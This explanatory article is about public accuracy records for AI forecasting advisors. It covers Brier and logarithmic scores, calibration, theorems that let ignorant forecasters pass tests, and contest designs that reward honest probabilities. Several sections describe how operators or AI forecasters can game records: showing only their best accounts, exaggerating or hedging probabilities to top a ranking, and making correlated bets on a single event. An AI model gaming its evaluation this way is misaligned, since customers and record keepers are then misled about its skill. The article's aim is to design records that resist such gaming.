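# Public accuracy records for AI advisors and how to keep them from being gamed

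## What a public track record is and who would want to game it

A public track record for an AI advisor is a published history of its answers, the outcomes that followed, and scores that compare the two. An advisor is any AI system whose forecasts, factual claims or recommendations people may rely on, whether a general chatbot or a specialised forecasting service. The operator is the person or organisation that runs it. Meteorologists have scored their forecasts this way since the mid-twentieth century, and forecasting tournaments later did the same for political and economic predictions.

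Public track records have become more useful because AI has made advice so cheap. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 blog post, describes a researched forecast that a commercial AI system produced in five minutes for $8. Most buyers can't check the reasoning behind such a forecast, so they look at how earlier ones turned out. A good record therefore brings in customers, which gives operators a reason to make theirs look better than it is.

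### From a question to a published score

Suppose a commuter asks an AI advisor whether the train drivers on her line will strike on Friday, and the advisor puts the chance at 80%. Before that answer can enter a record, somebody has to specify which line and day the question covers, and whether it counts as a strike if half the trains run. The record keeper stores the 80% with the time of the answer. The drivers walk out on Friday, and the keeper marks the true answer as "yes" based on the rail company's notice, a decision called the resolution.

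A formula then turns the answer and the outcome into a score. A common choice is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), where lower is better. The advisor scores 0.04, but it would have scored 0.64 if the trains had run. The published page shows the average of a few hundred of these scores and, if the keeper is careful, lists every question underneath.

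A single result reveals almost nothing about an advisor. A hit rate alone reveals little more, as Astral Codex Ten points out, because it depends on how hard the questions were. Anyone can be right every time about whether the sun will rise. Most records therefore compare forecasters with one another on the same questions, or with the price on a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a collective estimate of probability.

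### Forecasts, factual claims and recommendations

The commuter probably wants more than a forecast. The advisor might also tell her that the union's members voted for the strike by a wide margin and recommend that she work from home. The factual claim and the recommendation are both much harder to score than the forecast.

A forecast is easy to score when its date is near and its outcome is easy to observe. Nobody can look up the answer in advance, and afterwards most people agree on what happened. Distant questions are harder to score. The $8 forecast was about whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch, a forecasting startup, put the chance at 7%, its rival Preseen at 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) at 5 to 10%. The three agree, but they could share a mistake, and no one can score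 them before 2040. Scoring them may be impossible even then because, as FutureSearch noted in its answer, the country does not routinely count colds.

Factual claims are fairly straightforward to score because they can be checked against sources. If an AI advisor reports the result of a union ballot, for example, a checker can compare its answer with the result the union published. Scoring is harder when the claim is vague ("a wide margin") or the sources disagree.

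Recommendations are the hardest to score. Users can say which answer they prefer, but the commuter may prefer a confident answer to a correct one. Judging by results is also difficult, because if she follows the advice, nobody sees what would have happened that Friday if she had ignored it. Alexander (2026) describes the same problem for policy in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A question such as "if the Democrats win, will the economy be bad?" can resolve "yes" because a bad economy caused the win, in which case the answer doesn't show the effect of voting for them. He adds that when the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers are now turning to *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved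 game, change one decision and see what difference it made.

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) argues that profit, which measures the result of acting on advice, mixes accuracy with timing, bet size and appetite for risk. It cites an experiment in which six leading models traded real money for 57 days. Every model lost between 16% and 30.8% on the exchange Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket, a competing exchange, averaged 1.1%. Such a wide gap between the two exchanges is hard to explain by forecasting skill.

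A record of forecasts is the most reliable kind of track record available, and an operator may be tempted to cite it as evidence that the AI's unscored recommendations are also good.

### Forethought's proposal for reliability tracking

Some people want to extend track records to everything public figures say. *Design Sketches* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of advanced AI, proposes "reliability tracking". Software would collect a person's past public statements, sample and timestamp claims from them, and sort these into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would check the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against events, and the promises against what the person did and when. A browser widget would show readers a rating for each type of claim and a warning for unreliable sources. Readers could open the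 individual evaluations and adjust the method. Forethought estimates that one person's record would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars.

Public track records are meant to change what people say in the first place. Forethought argues that, at present, pundits who make bold wrong predictions simply make new ones. It contrasts a society where people expect honesty and look into suspected lapses, so honesty is usually the best policy, with one where lying is unremarkable and therefore often benefits the liar. Both states are stable, but easy tracking makes lying less worthwhile and might tip a society from the dishonest state towards the honest one.

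Forethought warns that people might game a track record by making only safe, boring statements or by deleting old ones that have aged badly. Its "best guess" at a remedy is to also measure who makes interesting claims and who deletes things. It suggests averaging over the plausible readings of vague claims and letting users pick the sources they trust on disputed subjects. It also expects unreliable sources to attack the ratings and perhaps build rival tools, so it considers an auditable method essential.

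These are design ideas, and Forethought does not report testing them against people trying to cheat. They also suit subjects with a fixed name, such as senators, whereas the operator of an AI advisor with a bad record can return under a new name. Forethought separately proposes public tests of AI systems for qualities such as calibration (whether 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time), flattery and bias towards the system's maker. It recommends changing the tests from time to time so that developers have less chance to tune their systems to them.

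### Four existing records

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which has AI systems estimate the probabilities of events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, some questions come from prediction platforms and others from databases of economic, financial and conflict data. ForecastBench compares the systems with superforecasters and the general public.

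*FutureEval*, from the forecasting website Metaculus, describes a leaderboard of major models that all work from one fixed prompt, tournaments in which developers' bots compete for $175,000 a year, and a human baseline set by hand-picked Pro Forecasters. A typical question in spring 2026 was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots so the bots could not copy them.

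Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, grew out of a PhD project at the University of California, Berkeley. Users enter a prompt, see two anonymous answers side by side and vote for the better one. By Arena's count, they have cast more than 82 million votes. The ranking measures which answers people prefer, not which are factually correct, according to The Next Web (2026).

Foresight Arena, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's system, takes yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and compares each AI agent's forecast with the market price. It stores forecasts and scores on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can easily rewrite. The leaderboard in their 2026 paper illustrates the method with simulated results. It uses real model names as placeholders and does not measure those models' skill.

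### How AI forecasters compare with the best humans

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. The newest comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026), found that a team of ten Metaculus Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be luck (p = 0.935). The Pros' lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten Pros still outscored every bot.

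A similar result came sooner on ForecastBench. Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected parity for November. By July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, led by one from the company Cassi AI. The comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024 and a statistical adjustment to carry them forward, and the institute says this adjustment grows less reliable with time.

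Critics have objected to the questions that ForecastBench takes from prediction markets. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the tested forecasters scored worse than the market price they had been given, and that none beat it after he corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's entry and the superforecasters' median came closest. This finding does not refute the parity between them, but staying near the price could explain part of it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a related point, that an AI anchored to markets will move whenever they move. Good Judgment sells human superforecasts, so it has an interest in the answer. The objection applies less to FutureEval, where the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts.

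Near-parity also matters for gaming. When skill separates the leaders by so little, a small unfair advantage can decide who comes first.

### Who gains from a false record

Operators who sell advice gain most directly from gaming a track record. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call independent verification of a forecasting record a "commercial prerequisite" for selling an agent, but much current marketing lacks it. One founder told the blog Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The blogger believed him, and the claim may well be true, but a customer who hears only the total cannot tell whether the company ran one such account or fifty.

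Developers of general models also have a stake, since The Next Web reports that AI labs consult Arena's rankings before releases. Arena, which keeps the record, has a stake too because it ranks models from companies that pay it for evaluations. Roof and Drew list OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among these customers in their report on a funding round that valued Arena at $1.7 billion. This doesn't prove bias, but a record keeper can leave results out.

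Sometimes the forecaster also keeps the record. The day after the November 2026 elections, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reported a Brier score of 0.086 for the company's own forecasters across 16 races, against 0.101 for the market. The company made the forecasts, chose which day's forecasts and market prices to compare, and published the result. Nothing suggests that the figures are wrong, but readers would have been less likely to hear about the comparison if Good Judgment had lost.

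### What an operator controls

An operator has four main levers, and honest participants in existing records use all of them:

- Questions. In FutureEval's spring 2026 tournament, one bot answered only 51 of 297 questions and had an average score good enough for the top five. Metaculus placed it 41st because it ranks by total score.
- Accounts. Preseen entered two bots in that tournament under its own name, and they came second and fifth.
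- Versions. Cassi AI kept refining its ForecastBench system between January and July 2026, so the product a customer buys may differ from the one that earned an earlier score.
- Timing. Foresight Arena's sample agent makes its forecast in the last ten minutes before the deadline, to catch the latest news.

None of these practices is cheating unless the published page hides it, for example when a company runs twenty bots and mentions only one.

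An operator mostly can't control the event itself, the resolution, rivals' forecasts, or the keeper's copy of an answer once it has been submitted. But advice with enough followers can change the event it concerns, and people with money at stake may pressure whoever reports the outcome. Astral Codex Ten mentions bettors who threatened journalists into covering up information that would have made them lose their bets.

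### What "manipulation-resistant" can mean

Designers use "resistant to gaming" for at least four different guarantees. The strongest is that an attack is impossible. Cryptography can come close to this for narrow acts, such as altering a forecast after submitting it. A weaker guarantee is that an attack is unprofitable. Under a suitable scoring formula, a forecaster that misstates the probability it believes expects a worse score. This works only if the operator cares about its expected score, and an operator trying to win a prize for first place may not.

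A record can also make manipulation detectable, as Forethought's log of deletions would. This works only if someone checks and the penalty is large enough to matter. Finally, a design can limit the damage from a successful attack. Metaculus takes the median of a team's answers to a yes-or-no question, so one absurd forecast among ten cannot move the result outside the range of the other nine.

Foresight Arena lets any blockchain address take part without approval, so an operator with twenty addresses can show customers only the best record. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov write that a record there "cannot be falsified or selectively reported". That is a reasonable description of a single address's history, but the guarantee doesn't prevent an operator from choosing among several addresses.

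## Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

The commuter's AI advisor put the chance of a strike at 80%. Suppose that was its real estimate, but its operator would publish whatever number makes the record look best. Under some scoring formulas, called strictly proper scoring rules, publishing any number other than 80% would worsen the score the operator should expect. The two most common are the Brier score and the logarithmic score.

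### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Let q be the probability the advisor believes and p the probability the operator publishes. The Brier score is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The advisor expects the first with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, so its expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) is the same whatever the operator publishes. The operator controls only (p − q)², which is zero when the published probability p equals the operator's belief q and positive otherwise. If the operator's belief is 80%, publishing 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, publishing 90% gives 0.17, and publishing 100% gives 0.20 (lower is better). Because the penalty is a square, a small exaggeration raises the expected score very little. Moving the forecast five points from the belief adds only 0.0025.

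The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the advisor gave to what happened, with the sign flipped here so that lower is better. The expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is also lowest at p = q. The two scores differ mainly in how they treat extreme mistakes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but an advisor that gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite logarithmic penalty, and its average stays infinite no matter how accurate its later forecasts are.

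The table shows the score an advisor should expect from each of four answers if it believes an event is 80% likely. It also includes two measures that are not strictly proper.

| Published probability | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty | Absolute error | Chance of a "correct call" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 80% |
| 80% (honest) | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 80% |
| 90% | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 80% |
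| 100% | 0.20 | infinite | 0.20 | 80% |

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) explains that a prize for first place can give forecasters a reason to exaggerate their probabilities, even under the two proper scores.

### Correct calls, absolute error and trading profit

Counting correct calls is the most familiar way to score a forecaster, but it ignores confidence. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests language models on 3,000 Polymarket questions, points out that forecasts of 55% and 95% count as the same call. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, give the extreme case of a forecaster who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't. This forecaster has a perfect hit rate, but its Brier score is 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always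 saying 50%.

Absolute error, the plain distance between forecast and outcome, is worse because it rewards exaggeration. An advisor that believes an event is 80% likely minimises its expected error by publishing 100%.

This problem can return when a record keeper tries to make a score easier to read. ForecastBench's main figure is now the Brier Index, which Kučinskas and colleagues define as one minus the square root of the average Brier score, written as a percentage. It turns a Brier score of 0.086 into about 71%. The index is not strictly proper, as a reader's comment rightly suggested, although Kučinskas and colleagues argue that it is because it always ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. On a single question, the index is one minus the absolute error, so an advisor that believes 80% expects a score of 68% if it reports 80%, and a score of 80% if it reports 100%. Over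 hundreds of questions the distortion almost disappears, because the average Brier score then varies little with luck.

Trading profit has a different flaw, which is that it can reward the less accurate forecaster. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, gives an example of an event with a true chance of 60% and a market price of 50%. One forecaster says 45% and another says 90%. The 45% forecast is closer to the truth, with an expected Brier score of 0.26 against 0.33. But the first forecaster bets against the event and expects to lose 10 cents on each $1 contract, while the second bets on it and expects to gain 10 cents. The direction of the bet depends only on whether the forecast is above or below the market price.

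Bet size and timing affect profit too. The trader who said 90% could earn ten times as much by buying ten times as many contracts, or twice as much per contract by buying earlier at 40 cents. Neither change would make the forecast more accurate.

### Murphy's three parts of the Brier score

A single Brier score doesn't explain why an advisor did well or badly. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it into three parts. First, group the forecasts by the probability stated. For each group, compare the stated probability with how often the event happened, and compare that frequency with the base rate, meaning how often the event happened across all the questions. Then:

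Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolving power

- Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. It depends on the questions and is the same for every advisor that answers them.
- Calibration error is the squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group, averaged over all forecasts.
- Resolving power is the squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the base rate, averaged in the same way. It is high when an advisor separates likely events from unlikely ones. Murphy's own term is "resolution", which has nothing to do with deciding a question's true answer.

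The split is exact when all forecasts in a group are identical, and approximate when a group covers a range such as 60% to 70%.

Suppose four advisors forecast whether the commuter's train will be late on each of 100 days, and it is late on 30 of them. The first always says 30%. The second says 10% on 50 days, and the train is late on 5 of them. It says 50% on the other 50 days, and the train is late on 25 of them. The third sorts the days into the same two groups but overstates its confidence, saying 0% instead of 10% and 70% instead of 50%. The fourth always knows whether the train will be late.

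| Advisor | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Resolving power | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 10% or 50% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 0% or 70% | 0.21 | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.195 |
| Perfect foresight | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |

The overconfident advisor has the worst calibration in the table but still beats the one that always says 30%. Its operator could easily fix the calibration by relabelling 0% as 10% and 70% as 50%. Relabelling can't help the advisor that always says 30%, because it gives the same forecast every day.

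The uncertainty term also explains why Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. If events happen only 5% of the time, an advisor can score 0.0475 without any skill by always saying 5%. That is a better score than the 0.086 that Kučinskas and colleagues report for superforecasters on ForecastBench.

### Why calibration alone is a poor public test

Calibration is attractive to publish because readers easily understand that 70% forecasts should come true about 70% of the time. But an advisor can be well calibrated just by looking up the base rate and repeating it. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every second day. A forecaster who always says 50% and one who correctly alternates between 100% and 0% both have zero calibration error, but their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0, respectively.

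On a limited number of questions, an honest forecaster can score worse than one who always repeats the base rate. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the questions' true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. Forecasters are scored by expected calibration error, a standard measure that groups identical forecasts and averages the gap between stated probability and observed frequency. An honest forecaster almost never states exactly the same probability twice, so each forecast forms its own group, with an observed frequency of either 0 or 1, and the forecaster's error is at least one third. A forecaster who always says 50% has an error that shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows.

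Grouping nearby forecasts reduces this effect but does not remove the incentive. Hartline and colleagues proved that, on every calibration measure known before theirs, a forecaster can replace all its forecasts with their average without scoring worse, whatever the outcomes.

### How a forecaster who knows nothing can pass

Repeating the base rate requires knowing it, but *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster can pass a calibration test without even that knowledge. The proof treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which chooses the weather. A forecaster can pass by choosing each forecast partly at random. Nature can make a forecaster who follows a fixed rule fail by sending sun whenever the forecast chance of rain is 50% or higher and rain whenever it is lower.

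*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), a review of the research that followed, sketches a proof. Suppose the forecaster may only use round numbers such as 0%, 1% and 2%, and Nature has to announce its plan first, as a set of probabilities for every possible sequence of weather. The forecaster could then calculate each day's chance of rain, round it and report it, and would be well calibrated over a long period. The minimax theorem in game theory implies that who announces a plan first makes no difference in a finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss. The forecaster must therefore have a random strategy that works whatever Nature's plan is. It needs only past forecasts and outcomes, provided that Nature can't see the day's random draw before choosing the weather.

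The forecasts this produces match the record when someone looks back over it, but they need not be any guide to tomorrow.

Other tests have the same weakness. In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved a theorem about any test of a single forecaster that meets two conditions:

- The test ends after a limited number of forecasts.
- A true expert, who knows the real probabilities, passes with high probability (say 95%), whatever those probabilities are.

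For every such test, a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can use a random strategy to pass with the same 95% probability, whatever happens. The theorem assumes that the forecaster knows the test and has unlimited computing power. Keeping the test secret doesn't necessarily help, because the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of possible tests.

A random choice among probability distributions is itself a probability distribution, so if Nature had a random plan that no forecaster could beat, a forecaster could announce that plan as its forecast. It would then be a true expert, and by the second condition it would have to pass.

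*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives an example. Suppose a forecaster passes by giving the actual sequence of outcomes a higher probability than a known benchmark did. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sequences. An ignorant forecaster picks one at random, declares it impossible, and spreads its probability over the other 1,023. Each of those now has a slightly higher probability than it had under the benchmark, so the forecaster fails only if the ruled-out sequence occurs and has about a 99.9% chance of passing.

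More time alone doesn't solve the problem. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, extended the result to tests that can run indefinitely but use only the forecasts actually made. To avoid this result, a test must also use predictions for situations that never arise, such as what the forecaster would have said on Friday if Thursday had been dry. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test that true experts pass and ignorant forecasters can't be sure of passing. However, Foster and Vohra note in their review that an ignorant forecaster can take an extremely long time to fail one test of this general kind.

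None of this lets an ignorant forecaster match an expert's expected Brier score on the same questions. The theorems concern tests that pass or fail a forecaster without comparing them to others. A fixed Brier score isn't a reliable pass mark either, since 0.20 may be excellent on hard questions and terrible on easy ones, and nobody knows the best achievable score in advance.

### Ways around the impossibility

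One way to prevent gaming is to accept that some true experts will fail. In Pomatto's example, the record keeper could require the forecaster to assign the actual outcomes at least 20 times the probability that the benchmark did. If the benchmark's probabilities are correct, no strategy has more than a 1 in 20 chance of passing. But a true expert would also fail in that case, because its probabilities would match the benchmark's.

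Pomatto studies a related approach in which the tester rules out some theories of how the world works before the test begins and rejects any forecast based on them. He shows exactly when such restrictions make reliable testing possible. This approach could suit a well-understood physical process, but it is hard to see which theories a record keeper could safely rule out for forecasts of strikes or elections.

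Limits on computing power can also stop ignorant forecasters from reliably passing a test. Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test in which the outcomes spell out a large number followed by its factors. Forecasters fail if they gave a low probability to a correct list of factors that then appeared. To be sure of passing, an ignorant forecaster would have to factor large numbers efficiently, which most computer scientists consider infeasible on ordinary computers. This shows that faking expertise can require far more computation than checking it, but the test is artificial, and the tests used in real track records may still be easy to fake.

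The most practical option is to compare forecasters with one another. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes checking calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. For example, one check would cover all the months in which one forecaster put the chance of rising unemployment at 40% and another put it at 30%. Unemployment can't have risen in both 40% and 30% of those months, so if the forecasters keep disagreeing like this, at least one of them must fail the test.

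A true expert provably always passes the test in the long run, whatever the other forecasters do. An ignorant forecaster tested alongside a true expert fails except under a set of true probabilities that is "small" in a technical sense, which doesn't necessarily mean improbable. Without a true expert, a stricter version usually prevents two ignorant forecasters from both passing, but it may still pass one of them, and it fails some true experts. It also assumes that the forecasters don't coordinate their random choices. If they do, they can act as a single forecaster and pass together. The test needs a lot of data because, even with forecasts rounded into ten bands, two advisors can produce 100 combinations and three can produce 1,000.

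Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *Comparative testing of experts* uses a simpler test that needs only a fixed number of forecasts. The test multiplies together the probabilities each forecaster gave to the outcomes that occurred, and chooses the forecaster with the larger product. If one advisor says 80% and another says 60% on each of ten questions, and eight of the events happen, the first advisor's product is about 2.5 times as large. At the same rate over 40 questions, it is about 39 times as large. Adding up logarithmic scores gives the same ranking, so a record that publishes them for a shared set of questions already provides the results of this test.

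A comparative test identifies the informed forecaster only if there is one. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that when no forecaster is informed, they can still pass comparative tests meant to certify that at least one of them knows the truth. A forecaster who knows the scoring method and exactly how its rival makes forecasts is also in the same position as one facing a known test alone. This is a good reason to hide rivals' forecasts until everyone has answered.

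### Calibration measures that don't reward misreporting

Some researchers have recently tried to repair calibration measures instead of replacing them. A common way to game these measures is to use easy questions to cancel out bad luck on hard ones. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecaster that faces coin flips, then events that certainly won't happen, then events that certainly will. Suppose it says 50% for 100 coin flips and 54 come up heads. It can then say 50% for eight events that it knows won't happen, so that exactly 54 of its 108 forecasts of 50% come true. Its calibration is now perfect, but it has given eight useless forecasts for events it could have predicted with certainty. The Brier score would penalise each of those eight by 0.25.

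Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues found in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) that all existing calibration measures except proper scoring rules could be gamed in this general way. They don't regard proper scoring rules as true calibration measures, because even a perfect forecaster of coin flips gets a Brier score of 0.25 instead of 0. They propose averaging the calibration error over many random subsets of the questions, because a forecaster can balance its errors across the full set but not across every subset at once. Under this measure, an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest any strategy can achieve.

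Random subsets don't remove the incentive to hedge that *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) identifies in a measure designed for people who act on forecasts. A forecaster who is certain of an event can say 75% without hurting its score, then use that answer to offset bad luck on questions where 75% is its real estimate.

When forecasters must submit all their answers before any outcome is known, a scoring rule can make honesty exactly optimal. Hartline and colleagues divide the forecasts into those below a threshold and those at or above it. In each group, they add up the differences between forecasts and outcomes and square the total. They add the two squares, divide by the square of the number of questions, and average the result over all thresholds between 0 and 1. The proof that honesty is optimal resembles the one for the Brier score. The expected score is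 a squared error that honest forecasts reduce to zero, plus a term that the forecaster can't change.

An advisor that answers questions continuously sees some outcomes before making later forecasts. Gokul and colleagues proved that no calibration measure can make honesty exactly optimal in this case. After a rare run of bad luck, an honest forecaster can look badly calibrated and gain by misreporting later answers to compensate. The researchers reduced this gain by modifying an existing measure to ignore errors small enough to be due to chance, then adding a small multiple of the Brier score. With this change, the advantage of misreporting shrinks almost exponentially as the number of questions grows.

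An advisor that always states the base rate is calibrated, so even a perfect calibration measure would give it an error close to zero over a long record. A record keeper can use calibration to show readers how literally to take an advisor's percentages, but needs a Brier or logarithmic score on shared questions to show which advisor knows more.

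## Why ranking advisors rewards gambling

Most records rank advisors from best to worst. If customers and prize money go mainly to the top-ranked advisor, an operator cares less about its advisor's expected score than about its chance of ranking first. A proper scoring rule then no longer ensures that honest forecasting is the operator's best strategy.

If ten forecasters all believe that an event is 70% likely and all report 70%, they tie, and a random tie-break gives each a 10% chance of first place. If one of them reports 100% instead, it has a 70% chance of first place, because it wins whenever the event happens, with a perfect Brier score of 0 against 0.09 for the others. When the event doesn't happen, it scores 1 against their 0.49 and comes last. Its expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30, but it is seven times as likely to win.

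The other nine can work this out too. In one stable outcome, seven forecasters report 100% and three report 0%. Each then has a 10% chance of winning (a seventh of 70%, or a third of 30%), and anyone who switches lowers their own chance. A forecaster who reported 70%, which all ten believe, would be certain to lose. The average of the ten reports is still 70%, but the ranking shows only who guessed right.

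A different scoring formula can't fully solve this. Witkowski and colleagues proved that when a contest picks its winner without randomness, honest reporting can't always be strictly better than every alternative. Such a contest has a finite number of possible results, but a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some false reports do just as well as the truth.

### Whether more questions restore honesty

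Organisers often assume that exaggerating forecasts stops helping over many questions because luck averages out, and this is partly true. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a forecaster who knows the exact probabilities competing against 30 others under the scoring rule Metaculus then used. Over five questions, honest forecasts put this forecaster in the top three 13.46% of the time, not much better than the 9.7% expected from luck alone. Distorting one forecast raised the figure to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. With about ten questions, distorting one forecast helped much less.

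However, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, proved that the assumption is false in general, because a forecaster who is far ahead can gain by being too cautious. For example, a forecaster who is rightly 90% sure of every answer might compete against a rival who knows nothing and always says 50%. Over ten questions, reporting 90% wins outright only if at least eight answers turn out as expected. Reporting 70% worsens the expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.13, but it wins outright with only seven. The leader's chance of winning rises from about 96% to 99%. The incentive to hedge shrinks quickly as questions are added, though it never quite disappears. Over 32 questions, the leader would win more than 99.9% of the time by reporting honestly.

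Monroe and colleagues also proved that two forecasters of similar skill will report roughly what they believe if each is unsure what the other will say and neither expects to win easily. They expect forecasters to exaggerate again when there are more than two strong contenders, because each then has to beat the best of the others. Several AI systems are close together at the top of ForecastBench, so a prize for first place there would probably encourage exaggeration.

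### Gambling in real contests

Witkowski and colleagues cite an interview with Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. Landgraf modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize". *wisdom of week 20* (2017), a blog post that quotes the same interview, reports his estimate that his honest forecasts had a 15% chance of a top-five place and his optimised ones had a 25% chance, although the second figure is for two entries.

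One win doesn't prove that the strategy works, but other contestants have recommended it. Arfa (2015), who came 79th of 341 in an earlier year of the same contest, gave a talk advising entrants to "gamble more" by adjusting a few predictions by hand. He noted that most of the top teams and most of the bottom teams had done this.

### Betting on one event behind many questions

Gambling works best when many questions depend on the same event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes an AI forecaster in September 2024 that has to answer political and economic questions about 2025, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on November's presidential election. An honest forecaster estimates each probability under a Republican win and under a Democratic win, then averages the two,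 weighted by how likely each win is. To maximize its chance of topping the leaderboard, a forecaster would instead pick one winner and answer every question as if that result were certain. If the election is evenly balanced, this strategy has about a 50% chance of an excellent score and a 50% chance of a terrible one.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with coins. A hidden flip of a fair coin determines whether every later flip has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and expects an average logarithmic penalty of 0.69 either way. A gambler who always says two thirds expects 0.64 if the later flips favour heads and 0.87 if they favour tails, which is worse on average than the honest forecaster's penalty. But if a second gambler always says one third, one of the two gamblers will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster over a long series.

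The gamble works because the flips are linked. Over 100 unconnected flips of a fair coin, the gambler who says two thirds needs at least 59 heads to beat the honest forecaster, which happens about 4% of the time. With the hidden coin, the gambler wins about 48% of the time. Adding more unconnected flips would lower the gambler's chance of winning further, while adding more linked flips would bring it closer to 50%.

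Operators don't have to intend any of this. If many models have different biases, the one whose bias happened to match the election result is likely to come first, and its score will overstate its skill. Paleka and colleagues were unsure whether the AI forecasters of 2025 were making such bets, because their answers were not very consistent with one another.

### A lottery that rewards honesty

Witkowski and colleagues restore the incentive to be honest by choosing the winner partly at random. Their method has four steps:

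1. Score each answer as one minus its Brier score, so that higher is better.
2. Give each of the n forecasters a 1/n chance of winning a point for that question. Then adjust this chance by 1/n times the gap between the forecaster's score and the average score of the others.
3. Draw the winner of the point at random, using those chances.
4. After all the questions, give the prize to the forecaster with the most points, breaking ties at random.

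Suppose three advisors put the chance of the commuter's train strike at 80%, 50% and 20%. If the drivers strike, the advisors' chances of winning the point are 47%, 36% and 17%, respectively. If they don't, the chances are 17%, 36% and 47%. An advisor that believes 80% has a 40.8% chance of winning the point if it reports 80%, but only 39.5% if it reports 100%. An advisor can't change its rivals' scores, so it can improve its chance only by improving its own expected Brier score, which is best when it reports the probability it believes.

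Honesty gives forecasters their best chance of winning the overall prize only if they see the questions as independent, meaning that the outcome of one question and rivals' answers to it give no information about the other questions. A better chance of any point then always means a better chance of the prize. If questions are linked, a point may matter more when the forecast event happens than when it doesn't, because the same event could also decide whether the contest is close. The forecaster would then gain by shifting the forecast towards the outcome that makes the point matter more.

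Witkowski and colleagues call this version I-ELF. Their simpler version, ELF (Event Lotteries Forecasting), averages each forecaster's chances across all questions and draws a single winner. ELF rewards honesty even when questions are linked, but it rarely picks the best forecaster. With 100 forecasters, even a perfect one has at most a 2% chance of winning.

### How many questions the lottery needs

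Counting points makes the best forecaster increasingly likely to win as questions are added, but it takes a very large number of them. In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) estimated that the original proof required on the order of a million questions for 100 forecasters. They found a tighter proof and a softer selection rule that needs fewer questions. The table uses their formulas to show how many questions guarantee a 95% chance of picking, from 100 forecasters, someone whose expected Brier score is within 0.1 of the best.

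| Method | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Highest total score, if everyone is honest | about 1,500 |
| Lottery with a count of points (I-ELF) | about 444,000 |
| Softer selection rule | about 166,000 |

These are worst-case guarantees, so a real contest might need far fewer. But 0.1 is a very wide margin for a Brier score, and narrowing it to 0.01 would multiply every figure by 100.

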